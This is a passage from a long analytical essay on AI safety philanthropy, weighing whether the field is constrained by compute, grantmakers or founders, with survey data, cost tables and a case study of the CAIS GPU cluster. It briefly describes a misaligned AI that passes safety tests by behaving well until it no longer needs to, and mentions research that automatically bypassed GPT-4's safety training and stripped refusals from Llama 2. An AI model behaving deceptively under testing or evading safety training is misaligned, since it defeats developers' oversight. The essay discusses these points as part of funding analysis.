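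It was already clear that organisations can spend money faster on goods and services than on new staff. Sceptics replied that money spent on researchers achieves far more than money spent on facilities, though this might change if researchers solved the basic problems and the remaining work needed a lot of compute.

Recent figures from MATS, the mentoring programme, broadly fit this account. *AI safety undervalues founders*, by someone who helped build the programme, reports that applications are growing 2.2-fold a year from would-be mentors and 1.8-fold from would-be fellows, while the number of researchers who end up working in the field grows only 1.25-fold. The writer concludes that the main constraints are training programmes and founders, and would like the field to be 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. Growth of 25% a year would make it about six times larger in that time, and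 is about half the rate that Chuzeville's model predicts for the field's capacity.

The comparison is rough, because a researcher and a dollar of useful spending are different things. The writer also admits to having less evidence than they would like and, as a founder, a stake in the conclusion. But the figures show that willing people are not scarce. Even would-be mentors are coming forward faster than the field can use them, though some may not be good enough.

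Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants at Coefficient Giving, thinks the shortage is of people who choose what to fund. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), he writes that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars in the next several years, and that most of it depends on a tiny number of advisers. He expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If the organisation hires one fewer, that money usually goes unspent for another year.

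At those rates, giving out the $6.84 billion in Chuzeville's model for 2028 would take between 68 and 228 grantmakers. Marcus Abramovitch, in a reply to Muehlhauser, assumes that about 50 people do this work full time today. But Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026 from its main donor alone. That is more than the $0.92 billion Chuzeville thinks the field could responsibly use in 2028, although he counts only strict AI safety and Coefficient Giving's grants probably cover more.

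Muehlhauser's team spends a growing share of its time creating projects that nobody has applied to run. Staff identify a gap, look for a founder and help that person start. This takes far more staff time per dollar granted than reviewing applications, so the field's shortage of founders also causes a shortage of grantmakers.

Several replies dispute that there is a shortage of grantmakers. Scott Alexander named five organisations that could use an extra $10 million. Muehlhauser answered that a good organisation may still have a funding gap because it wants other funders, because the extra work would fall below Coefficient Giving's standard, or because his staff have had no time to look again. Only the last reason would come from a shortage of grantmakers. Abramovitch estimated that about 1,400 people work full time on AI safety, or 28 for each grantmaker, which he thinks is a light load.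 A Coefficient Giving employee replied that this ratio leaves out the people grants could bring into the field.

Applicants also have reasons to doubt this view. A commenter posted what they said was Coefficient Giving's rejection email for these jobs, which mentions over 1,500 applications. The career coach jenba, who has advised more than 70 people trying to move into the field, calls the message of a desperate talent shortage "deeply misleading". Organisations and applicants can both be right if few people meet a very high hiring standard. If the standard is higher than it needs to be, part of the shortage is the funders' choice, and they could end that part quickly. *AI safety undervalues founders* gives this some support, saying that grantmakers have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations.

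The disagreement probably depends on whether grantmakers can create good projects. Aaron Scher, another commenter, argues that if there is a lot of money and few strong applicants, extra grantmakers are useful mainly if they can do this, and he has seen no evidence that persuades him they can. Muehlhauser says his team has had strong success so far, but gives no figures.

Donors could test whether the shortage of judges matters by comparing funders that judge grants differently. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people from the community, sometimes including Alexander, for a month or two to distribute millions of dollars. If its grants turned out as well as Coefficient Giving's, careful judgement would be worth less than Muehlhauser thinks. Julian Hazell, who also makes grants at Coefficient Giving, believes AI safety funders already investigate grants less rigorously than they did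 a year ago, so there may be some evidence even without a planned experiment.

This argument does little at first to weaken the case for giving compute to human researchers, because the compute goes to people who already have projects and supervisors. But there are only so many such people, which limits how much donors can spend this way. Large grants for agents need few people per dollar. One of Hobbhahn's third-stage grants, at $108 million, would use up a new grantmaker's first-year total in a single decision. But somebody must first find a person able to run the pipeline and agree on a measure with them, and Hobbhahn says the best candidates have other good options. Agents can carry out more of a research leader's ideas without adding any leaders. The argument would fail for both kinds of compute if established leaders, given several times their present budget and no new staff, produced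 several times as much useful work.

### Experiments and the sharp left turn

*AI safety undervalues founders* rejects the idea that the field has too few good research directions. It lists AI control, interpretability and several others that could absorb more people, and suggests paying for contests and prizes if ideas do turn out to be scarce. The forum commenter mentioned earlier would still put very little extra charitable money into compute-based experiments. That commenter thinks AI companies already run many of them, and that none addresses the fundamental barriers to alignment.

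Transformer reports that safety research, which like AI research was once mainly academic, is moving inside the companies that build the models. A donor should therefore ask what an outside group would run that a company would not. An outside group can, for example, check a company's claims about its own product, or publish a result that would embarrass the company. Because companies already run many experiments, outsiders have reason to choose different ones, but they have reason to run fewer only if they would copy the companies' work.

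The other half of the objection relies on the "sharp left turn", the worry that an AI system's capabilities will at some point extend quickly to many new kinds of task, while the training that made it behave well will not extend to them. The reasoning starts from the idea that a system with false beliefs about physics or software is corrected when its plans fail, but nothing corrects a system with slightly wrong goals, because it can pursue those goals very competently.

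People often illustrate this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever made our ancestors leave more descendants, and for a long time drives such as hunger and sexual desire had that effect. Later, people learned to do things their ancestors' environment had never required, such as flying to the Moon, and they also invented contraception. Their abilities had extended far beyond the conditions that produced them, but they did not come to want as many descendants as possible.

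If AI develops in this way, experiments on today's models only show how systems behave before the turn. A team could spend $100 million showing that a training method keeps a model honest in a million test conversations and still not know whether the method would work on a system with much broader abilities. A misaligned system that understood its situation could also pass the same tests as an aligned one, because it would have a reason to behave well until it no longer needed to.

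People disagree about whether to expect such a turn, and much of the disagreement is about the comparison with evolution. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* attributes the human jump to culture. The animals of one generation together take billions of learning steps, but almost everything they learn is lost when they die. Once humans could pass knowledge on through culture, it began to accumulate. AI training already keeps what it learns from one step to the next, so it can't get a comparable jump this way. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, also concludes that human evolution is a poor analogy. It focuses more on whether AI systems will learn on their own, as people do when they notice that their ideas don't fit together. A system that can do this could go well beyond its training data, even if the analogy with evolution is poor.

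A commenter on *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* is optimistic about experiments because capabilities have grown fairly smoothly, so developers can learn from each generation of models and fix what was missing before they train the next. The reply, which its writer admits is uncharitable, is that this amounts to expecting no sharp left turn because there has not been one yet. The commenter concedes that the argument could fail if AI systems improve themselves without human involvement. Stein-Perlman and MacAskill want donors to buy AI labour during such a period. The objection is therefore strongest against saving money for an intelligence explosion, and weaker against experiments on models that change gradually.

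The economics blogger Nicholas Decker takes nearly the opposite view. Quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell*, he compares alignment with aviation safety, where engineers fix one small problem after another and need no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. He doubts that researchers will find anything deep without working with the systems themselves. If he is right, progress can come only from experiments, but the case for donors funding them is weaker than it seems, because he also thinks alignment research is simply capabilities research, which companies would pay for anyway, and because those companies own the systems that most need testing.

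*Where I Am Donating in 2024* reports the same split among experts. Some think methods like today's will work, and others think alignment needs fundamentally new ideas. The writer, who claims no expertise in AI, leans towards the second view.

One experiment that could change minds on both sides is to train a small model to behave well, sharply raise its abilities through further training on other tasks, and see whether the good behaviour lasts. Beforehand, each side would write down the result it expected and how far a different result would change its mind. If researchers could repeatedly predict which safeguards would break, the claim that experiments cannot deal with the sharp left turn would look much weaker. Researchers would probably learn more from safeguards that broke than from ones that held, because a sceptic can always say that the jump in ability was too small. A sceptic who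 could name no result that would change their mind would be hard to answer, but would also give donors little guidance.

The objection applies to experiments regardless of who runs them, so it counts against buying compute for human researchers and against most of Hobbhahn's pipelines. It may be a bigger problem for the pipelines, because they depend on measures that existing models can be scored on. It does not count against agents that do conceptual work, but even Hobbhahn expects many grants for such agents to fail early. A donor who accepts the objection therefore has reason to fund small trials but little reason yet to buy compute in bulk.

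### Who checks a compute budget

That commenter was replying in a forum thread that began with a narrower question about value for money. The person who started the thread supports AI safety work but was worried by the compute budgets they had heard about. They pointed out that $10,000 is comparable to a year's giving by a committed donor and starts to be comparable to the cost of saving a life through the best global health charities. They asked what kind of AI safety discovery would be worth $50,000, which rents 100 GPUs for about ten days at $2 per GPU-hour.

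Someone asked why the question was about compute when a single researcher's salary is much larger. The thread's author replied that spending under some of these budgets could reach the amount of a high salary within a month, or even within days. The author also thought that organisations consider carefully which posts to fill before advertising them, whereas an individual experiment may get far less scrutiny or none. The commenter who doubted that $10,000 of compute could spoil a worthwhile project reasoned that staff typically cost far more.

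Both sides can be right because they are considering different amounts of compute spending. With a salary of $200,000, $10,000 of compute adds 5% to the cost of a researcher's year, and a formal review could easily cost more than it saved. Running 137 GPUs continuously for a month costs $200,000. Running 2,000 GPUs all year, as in the earlier example, costs as much as 175 such salaries. At that scale the researcher's time is a tiny part of the cost, and using it well is little evidence that the compute is used well.

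The evidence for lax scrutiny is thin, since the thread contains only an impression and no specific experiment. Experiments also need less checking than hires in one respect, because a team can stop a bad run after a day. A sample of experiments costing more than $50,000 would settle the matter if it included the reason given for each beforehand and what anyone did differently afterwards. If reviewers who saw only the original reasons would have approved nearly all the experiments, extra scrutiny would add little.

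As it stands, this is mainly an argument against the earmarked compute that Tyler John defended, because credits that only buy GPU-hours give a researcher little reason to ask whether an experiment is worth its price. It applies less to Hobbhahn's staged grants for agents, provided the funder can trust the measure.

Reviewing every large experiment would also take time from experienced researchers and grantmakers, who Muehlhauser says are scarce. Funders could save some of that time by giving each team one budget for both staff and compute, letting it run small experiments freely, and asking for a written case only when a single run would cost as much as a hire.

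## Do researchers outside the companies lack compute?

GradientDissenter believes that outside researchers underrate compute, based on conversations with personal contacts. Surveys reach more people, but most respondents work on AI in general, and the most detailed survey is more than four years old. Nobody seems to have published a similar survey of safety nonprofits.

### What the surveys found

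In mid-2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, asked AI researchers in the United States what limited their work. CSET listed about 31,000 people who had published at leading AI venues or held AI jobs in industry, and received 533 responses, 123 of them incomplete (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024, *Resource Democratization*). Two thirds of the people who finished the survey worked in academia.

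Most respondents valued people more than compute. When asked about the project that had contributed most to their field, 90% said specialised knowledge or talent had been very or extremely important, and 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If the budget of their current project doubled, 52% would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents had also rejected or abandoned projects for lack of data or people more often than for lack of compute. But 76% had at least sometimes revised a project in the previous two years because they did not have enough compute.

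Compute may still be useful to academics despite these answers. Of the academics, 82% did at least some of their work on their institution's own machines, which were already paid for, so they would naturally spend new money on staff. People also choose problems that suit their equipment. One respondent chose projects because they did not need much compute, and thought there were "several lifetimes worth of projects" of that kind. This fits GradientDissenter's claim that outsiders have adapted to small budgets, but it also suggests that some of them lose little by doing so.

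The researchers who already used the most compute worried most about getting enough, and academics among the heavy users worried more than any other group. Gelles and colleagues conclude that a general subsidy could widen the gap between heavy and light users, because heavy users would be the most eager to apply. A donor who only wants good safety research may not mind that, but a few groups would probably use most of the money. CSET's report on the survey, *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023), adds that most academics did not see compute as a major reason to leave for industry. That weakens the case for using a shared cluster to keep people out of the companies, although heavy users were more likely to give compute as a reason.

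Fewer than 2% of the people on the list responded, all before ChatGPT came out. A smaller survey from April 2024, reported in *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), had gloomier results. It covered 50 academic AI researchers, mostly doctoral students, at 35 institutions. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Four GPUs for five days is 480 GPU-hours, which costs less than $1,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 66% rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at 3 out of 5 or lower. The researchers recruited respondents through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, which may have attracted people with complaints.

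Khandelwal and colleagues also measured how long it would take to train existing models from scratch on such equipment. Pythia-1B, a small open model with about a billion weights, would take 41 days on four A100 GPUs, a data-centre chip, with default settings, and 18 days with the best combination of known efficiency methods. Some of what looks like a shortage of chips is therefore a shortage of engineering knowledge, which a few engineers could supply to many groups. Even with those methods, a version of the model with 6.9 billion weights would take 170 days on the same four GPUs.

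Newer work has not replaced these surveys. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, published in November 2026, still uses the 2024 figures for academic access to GPUs. It also reports that the compute used to train notable AI models doubles about every five months. If that rate had held from April 2024 to November 2026, the compute behind a leading model would have grown about 70-fold, and an academic who still had four GPUs would have fallen much further behind the companies. How much this matters depends on the research. Someone who studies open-weight models needs enough chips to run them, but not to train them.

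Other recent evidence is less direct. In a survey for the *Strategic White Paper on AI Infrastructure for Particle, Nuclear, and Astroparticle Physics* (2025), nearly 75% of respondents supported large shared GPU facilities, but this doesn't show that they would choose them over cash. When CSET asked which kinds of government help would be useful, 325 people chose grants and 268 chose compute.

Studies of published papers disagree about whether compute makes research more influential. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found that papers whose teams had more compute tended to get more citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined papers from leading language processing conferences and reached the conclusion in its title. Neither result is much use to a donor, because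 strong groups tend to attract both money and citations, and a highly cited paper does not necessarily make AI safer.

### Compute budgets per person

Safety training programmes give people much more compute than the typical academic had in 2024, and the amounts are rising quickly. MATS offered its summer 2026 fellows $12,000 of compute for 12 weeks, or about $4,300 a month. The autumn budget was $8,000 a month. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS offers up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks and up to $8,000 on the others. The higher amount is 2.5 times a fellow's monthly stipend of $6,400 and enough to rent 11 GPUs continuously.

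Anthropic runs a similar programme for researchers from outside the company and gives each of them about $15,000 a month for compute. Its fellows mainly use open models and public APIs, which they could also use at a nonprofit. More than 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts produced papers, so a budget of this size is probably enough for publishable work in several areas of safety.

The rising budgets suggest that the people who run these programmes think fellows can use more compute, though some of the increase may pay for AI coding agents rather than larger experiments. Fellows also may not spend their full budgets. MATS and Anthropic could easily help settle the question by publishing how much of each budget fellows spend, and what those who reach the limit would have done with more. If most fellows spend well under $16,000, a donor has little reason to offer $50,000.

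Company researchers almost certainly have more compute than outside researchers, though no company publishes a figure per person. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. This includes compute for serving customers. If a tenth went to research experiments and 5,000 people shared it, each would have $1 million a year, about five times the highest MATS rate. Both assumptions are guesses, but a smaller research staff or a larger share for experiments would widen the gap.

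Company researchers are also spending a lot on AI agents. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from October 2026, OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents doubles roughly every month. The 2022 and 2024 surveys were mostly about GPUs, so they don't cover the agents a researcher might now want. An outside group could have all the GPUs it needs and still lack money for agents.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

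Compute can also run short inside a company. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try to solve the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people within four years. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over the four years. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, then use large amounts of compute to scale up its work.

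OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year later. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never received anything close to 20%. The leaders of the team, which had about 25 members, could ask for extra GPUs between the quarterly budget rounds, but OpenAI's management routinely refused. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

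*Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an anonymous online summary, puts the team's actual share of compute at 1% to 2%, often on the oldest hardware. It appears to summarise a New Yorker investigation whose reporters interviewed more than 100 people, according to Mother Jones (2026). The summary is weak evidence for the exact share, but Kahn's sources also said the team got far less than OpenAI had promised.

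The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little until the fourth year. And because OpenAI promised a share of the compute it had in July 2023, the pledge became a smaller share of its total compute as the company grew. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year. If its compute had grown at that rate since the promise, the full pledge would have been less than 1% of the company's total by July 2026.

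For donors, the episode is some evidence of demand for compute. A small team that had been told to plan for a very large amount of compute came up with projects that needed it, and one of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. This supports GradientDissenter's suggestion that researchers who expect little compute plan small experiments. But the team worked with OpenAI's own models and engineers, so the amount it needed may not be a good guide to what an outside group of 25 could use.

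### A limit on useful spending

The amount that can usefully be spent on compute for human researchers is the number of researchers multiplied by the cost of the compute each can use well. Both numbers are uncertain. *AI Safety Researcher Shortage Reaches Crisis Point as Frontier Risks Accelerate* estimates that there are about 1,100 safety researchers worldwide. This figure is weakly sourced but roughly consistent with Marcus Abramovitch's estimate that 1,400 people work full time on AI safety in all roles. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review, many of the available sources on the field's workforce are outdated or unreliable.

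Not all 1,100 researchers would need a donor's help, because some work at AI companies that supply compute and others do research that needs hardly any. The table therefore also shows the result for half of them, though half is a guess. The figures are based on a price of $2 per GPU-hour and on everyone spending the full budget all year.

| Yearly compute per person | Basis | GPUs running all year | 550 researchers | 1,100 researchers |
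|---|---|---|---|---|
| $52,000 | MATS, summer 2026 | 3 | $29 million | $57 million |
| $192,000 | Highest MATS rate, January 2027 | 11 | $106 million | $211 million |
| $1 million | Rough guess for an OpenAI researcher | 57 | $550 million | $1.1 billion |

At the highest MATS rate, 550 researchers would use $106 million a year, close to GradientDissenter's guess of $100 million. The agreement is partly luck, since the headcount could easily be wrong by half, but researchers could realistically use $100 million a year without working very differently. Spending $1 billion a year would take about $1.8 million per researcher, enough to run more than 100 GPUs day and night. To use all of the $6.84 billion in Chuzeville's model for 2028, each researcher would need to run about 710 GPUs.

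If the number of researchers rose 25% a year, as the MATS figures suggest, and budgets per person stayed the same, the $106 million would grow to only about $166 million after two years.

Averages can mislead because a few heavy users could account for most of the total. A researcher who keeps 2,000 GPUs busy uses $35 million of compute a year, so 29 such researchers would use about $1 billion a year. The case for a $1 billion budget therefore depends less on the number of safety researchers than on whether about 29 of them have projects that deserve that much compute. CSET's finding that demand is concentrated among heavy users makes that many such projects more plausible than the averages suggest, but it does not show that they exist.

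### When extra compute can replace extra staff

The limit treats the compute each person can use well as a fixed number. Economists would instead ask how easily one input can replace the other, and they often use a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is effective research effort, K is research compute and L is labour. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

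If a donor keeps adding compute while the staff stay the same, and σ is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling that depends only on the staff, because ρ is negative and K^ρ shrinks towards zero as K grows. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling, but each extra GPU-hour still adds less than the one before. The table shows how much research effort grows for a group that starts with compute and labour in balance, with γ set at one half.

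| Elasticity σ | 10 times the compute | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | no gain |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the effort | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the first tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the group's effort and the second adds about 9%. If the elasticity is below 1, a group that starts with too little compute for its staff would gain more than this at first.

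The last row uses one of the estimates in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu. They assume that a company gets its research effort as cheaply as it can, which means that its compute per worker should follow the price of labour relative to compute:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

They fitted this line to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, and the companies bought so much more of it per worker that the estimate of σ was 2.58.

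For their other estimate, Whitfill and Wu counted experiments at the scale of a company's largest models, dividing its research compute by the compute it used for training. As those models grew, the price of each experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as buyers do when they have no substitute. This version gives an elasticity of substitution of −0.10. Their economic model does not allow negative values, but this one is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

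Random error probably does not explain the disagreement. Even with the wider of Whitfill and Wu's two error margins, the first estimate stays above 1 and the second stays below it. The answer depends on whether a researcher needs a fixed amount of computation or a fixed number of experiments on models as large as the best ones. Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two estimates. The first has better data, but adding the size of the companies' training runs to the equation changed the result, which should not have happened if the first estimate were right.

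The data have other weaknesses. The headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024, and assumed that every company's research compute had always been a third of its training compute. An incorrect ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed the same, because the error would only shift the constant in the equation. But the ratio may well have changed. Epoch AI compared OpenAI with the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax and argues that a company at the frontier has to spend heavily on experiments, while one further behind can learn from the leaders and skip many of them. A company that caught up between 2014 and 2024 would have needed more research compute as it did so. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that such a change could make their second estimate badly wrong.

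### How far the estimates apply to safety work

The four companies were trying to improve their algorithms, and they needed to know whether an improvement would work in their next large model. An outside safety researcher can often study a behaviour in a small model, where an experiment needs the same amount of compute however large the companies' models become. The higher estimate therefore seems the better guide for much outside work. But research on small models is useful only if the behaviour, or the method for preventing it, is similar in large ones.

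Whitfill and Wu's model includes a factor for how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, researchers can run a thousand times as many useful experiments with the same compute. This factor probably varies widely between kinds of safety work. A bug in a testing tool may show up in any model, but a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested may appear only in the most capable ones.

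There is little support for spending billions on compute for existing researchers, whether small experiments predict the results of large ones well or badly. If they predict well, researchers can run cheap experiments, and will probably run out of time to design and interpret them before running out of money. If they predict badly, outsiders need experiments at nearly full size, and few outside groups have the engineers to run them. A donor could find out which case applies in a research area by paying for the same experiment on models of several sizes and checking whether results from the smaller models predicted the result from the largest.

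Outside groups also differ from the companies in whom they can hire. The estimates assume that a company can adjust its staff as prices change, but a nonprofit that cannot find an experienced research lead may have to buy compute instead of hiring. The same money would then produce less than it would in a company.

The estimates also end in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems had done none of the companies' research up to then. Once agents do some of it, compute supplies labour as well as experiments, which could remove the ceiling. Doubling both experiment compute (K) and labour (L) doubles research effort whatever the elasticity of substitution, so a donor who bought experiments and capable agents together could keep increasing research effort by spending more, even if the two were strict complements.

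That would work completely only if agents could do everything a researcher does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the more realistic case, in which research consists of many complementary tasks and only people can do some of them. The share that needs people shrinks as AI improves, but until it is very small, a fixed number of people can still limit what extra compute produces, because the tasks only they can do hold up the rest. The paper does not model whether a shortage of compute for experiments could hold research back, and cites Whitfill and Wu on that question.

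## Shared GPU clusters: cost, upkeep and use

A shared cluster can give many research groups both GPUs and engineers to run them. The best-documented example in AI safety is a free cluster run by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco.

### From application to job queue

The cluster has 32 machines with eight A100 GPUs each, 256 in all, according to CAIS's user guide. Each GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory. CAIS rents the machines from Oracle's cloud.

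A researcher first submits a project for approval. The project must be about the safety of machine learning, and CAIS excludes work that makes models more capable in general, even if it also makes them safer. The project's leader can then add up to four collaborators, or more if the staff agree. Approved groups have no cap on GPU-hours. To keep their access, leaders must report their progress at each of three yearly reviews, which fall in early February, June and October, just after the submission deadlines of three big machine-learning conferences.

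Users usually test their code on a GPU or two, then send the full job to a program called SLURM, which decides the order in which jobs run. A job's priority rises the longer it waits and falls if it needs many GPUs or if the group has recently used more than its share. Users pay nothing for GPU hours, but this system discourages waste because groups that ask for more GPUs than they need wait longer next time.

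No job on the cluster can run for more than 48 hours without special permission. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that training a model with 6.9 billion weights efficiently would take four A100s 170 days, or 16,320 GPU-hours. Even if all 256 GPUs could share the work perfectly, it would take about 64 hours, which is still over the limit. The cluster's rules suit many small experiments better than a few large ones. If GradientDissenter is right that outsiders should be planning much bigger projects, a donor would need to change the queue rules as well as buy more chips.

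Access has become harder to get. In April 2025 CAIS's application form was closed, with a note that the scheme was mainly for professors because capacity was limited. By September 2025 CAIS was taking new outside applications only from researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. These limits suggest that more people wanted free GPUs than CAIS could serve, but they are little evidence of how many would have paid.

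### What the cluster has produced

CAIS spent $2.8 million on the cluster in 2023, according to the summary of its tax filing in Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*. That year more than 200 researchers used it for 63 projects, which led to 36 papers, some of them still under review. The cost works out to about $44,000 per project and $78,000 per paper. CAIS reported in *AISN #45* (2024) that by the end of 2024 the cluster had supported about 350 researchers and 109 papers, which had more than 4,000 citations in total. It counted 77 of those papers as new in 2024. The two yearly counts add up to 113 rather than 109, probably because some papers under review in 2023 came out the next year and were counted twice.

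CAIS also asked users whether the cluster had made a difference. In the 2023 filing, 70% said their project would not have been possible "in their current scope" without it, and the other 30% said it had significantly sped up their work. These answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because people have a reason to praise something they receive free, and some of the projects might still have been possible in a smaller scope.

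The papers cover a range of topics. One showed how to bypass the safety training of GPT-4 and other models automatically, and another built a simple lie detector for language models that asks unrelated follow-up questions. Two others were about finding malware on Android phones and security flaws in source code, which many donors would not count as AI safety. In one of the best-known projects, researchers removed nearly all refusals from Meta's Llama 2 model for a few hundred dollars. Doing this hardly required a cluster, though the researchers may have needed one to find out how little it would cost.

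With 200 users and 256 GPUs, the average user has 1.3 GPUs, or about 11,200 GPU-hours a year. Akash, a marketplace for rented GPUs, listed an average price of $1.49 an hour for this type of A100 in November 2026, so each user's share is worth about $16,700 a year. MATS now offers a fellow on its technical tracks nearly that much compute in a month. CAIS's experience is therefore a good guide to what researchers produce with modest amounts of free compute, but not to what they would do with far more.

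CAIS does not seem to publish the cluster's utilisation. *Center for AI Safety*, a case study by WEKA, which sold CAIS its storage system, reports that utilisation rose from under 20% to 100%, but this refers to storage. GPU utilisation could have been much higher or lower.

### Other clusters and credit schemes

Coefficient Giving has paid for compute on a smaller scale. In March 2022 it recommended a three-year grant of $1,443,540 to Hofvarpnir Studios to build and run a cluster for Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, and a neighbouring research centre (Good Ventures, *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research*, 2022). The grant comes to about $481,000 a year, roughly a sixth of what CAIS spent in 2023.

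The follow-up grant, described in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025), was 79% larger, at $2,587,634 over three years. It went to the university so that the laboratory could buy compute itself, whereas the earlier grant paid a separate organisation to run a cluster. The funder evidently thought the compute was worth paying for again, but one laboratory is too few to show which arrangement works better.

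Governments run larger schemes that are not mainly for safety. The British government's AI Research Resource gives UK projects time on public supercomputers, including one in Cambridge with 1,024 Intel GPUs. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot offers researchers time on public and company machines. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs a scheme better suited to safety researchers. Its Alignment Project, launched in 2025, offers cloud credits as well as cash.

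Shared university clusters are not always open to independent safety groups. Empire AI, which serves universities in New York State, does not allow outside collaborators to use its machines, according to University at Buffalo CCR's *Empire AI Cluster Information*. Clusters can also have high utilisation and still waste much of their best hardware. NRP, another academic network, found that many jobs on its A100s did not need such powerful chips, so it limited their use and asked groups that do need them to apply.

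Voltage Park, a GPU cloud linked to the charity of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, rents chips to paying customers. An unofficial copy of its home page from April 2026 lists 36,000 GPUs, about 140 times as many as CAIS has, at prices from $1.99 an hour. A safety donor could copy this model and rent out the hours researchers did not use. But the cloud could earn the most from paying customers during a shortage, when researchers would also most need its chips.

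### The cost of a useful GPU-hour

A donor deciding whether to buy or rent can compare the two with a simple formula:

cost per useful GPU-hour = (P + R × T) ÷ (N × 8,760 × T × U)

P is the purchase cost, R is the yearly running cost, T is the years of use, N is the number of GPUs, U is utilisation, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Idle GPUs cost the owner nearly as much as busy ones, so halving utilisation nearly doubles the cost of each useful hour.

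Suppose a charity buys 256 H100s, the generation after the A100, in late 2026. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) lists single cards at $25,000 to $35,000 in July, so the example uses $30,000. Spheron rents out GPUs, so it has some interest in making ownership look expensive. The other figures are assumptions that a real buyer would replace with suppliers' quotes.

| Cost | Basis | Total over four years |
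|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 256 at $30,000 each | $7.68 million |
| Servers, network and storage | $10,000 per GPU | $2.56 million |
| Power, cooling and space | $750,000 a year | $3.00 million |
| Two engineers to maintain the machines | $500,000 a year | $2.00 million |
| Total | | $15.24 million |

The cluster provides 8.97 million GPU-hours over the four years, at $1.70 per available hour. A useful hour costs $2.12 at 80% utilisation, $3.40 at 50% and $5.66 at 30%.

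Rental prices are harder to pin down than the formula suggests. In mid-October 2026 an index of actual deals with specialist GPU clouds was at $2.74 per H100-hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Large clouds charge more. Amazon charged $5.97 an hour for H100s in prepaid blocks, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, last updated October 2026).

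Owning GPUs is cheaper than renting them once utilisation exceeds the ownership cost per available hour divided by the rental price. With a four-year life and the index price, that is 1.70 ÷ 2.74, or 62%. The table gives this break-even point for other prices and lifetimes.

| Rental price per H100-hour | Three years of use | Four years | Six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.99 (Voltage Park's lowest, April 2026) | Owning never wins | 85% | 66% |
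| $2.74 (index of deals, October 2026) | 76% | 62% | 48% |
| $3.53 (median advertised, October 2026) | 59% | 48% | 37% |
| $5.97 (Amazon, prepaid) | 35% | 28% | 22% |

These thresholds apply to a renter who pays only for the hours used. At Akash's November price, an H100 costs about $1,310 a month to run for 16 hours a day and $1,966 to run nonstop. A renter who reserves GPUs for a year usually pays for idle hours too, as an owner does. The comparison is then between $1.70 and the reserved price, and utilisation doesn't affect which is cheaper.

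The example also treats money spent today as equal to money spent later. A buyer pays $10.24 million at the start, which a donor could have kept invested instead. If that money would have earned 10% a year, the cost of an available hour rises to about $2.00, and the break-even point rises from 62% to 73%. Donors who expect their AI shares to grow much faster than that, as MacAskill does, have a stronger reason to rent.

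At an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour rather than $2, GradientDissenter's $100 million a year would rent about 3,800 GPUs year-round instead of 5,700. That is still about 15 times the size of the CAIS cluster. Buying 3,800 GPUs would cost about $152 million, at $40,000 each including servers. This would be cheaper than renting only if researchers used the GPUs more than 57% of the time.

### Depreciation, staff and idle time

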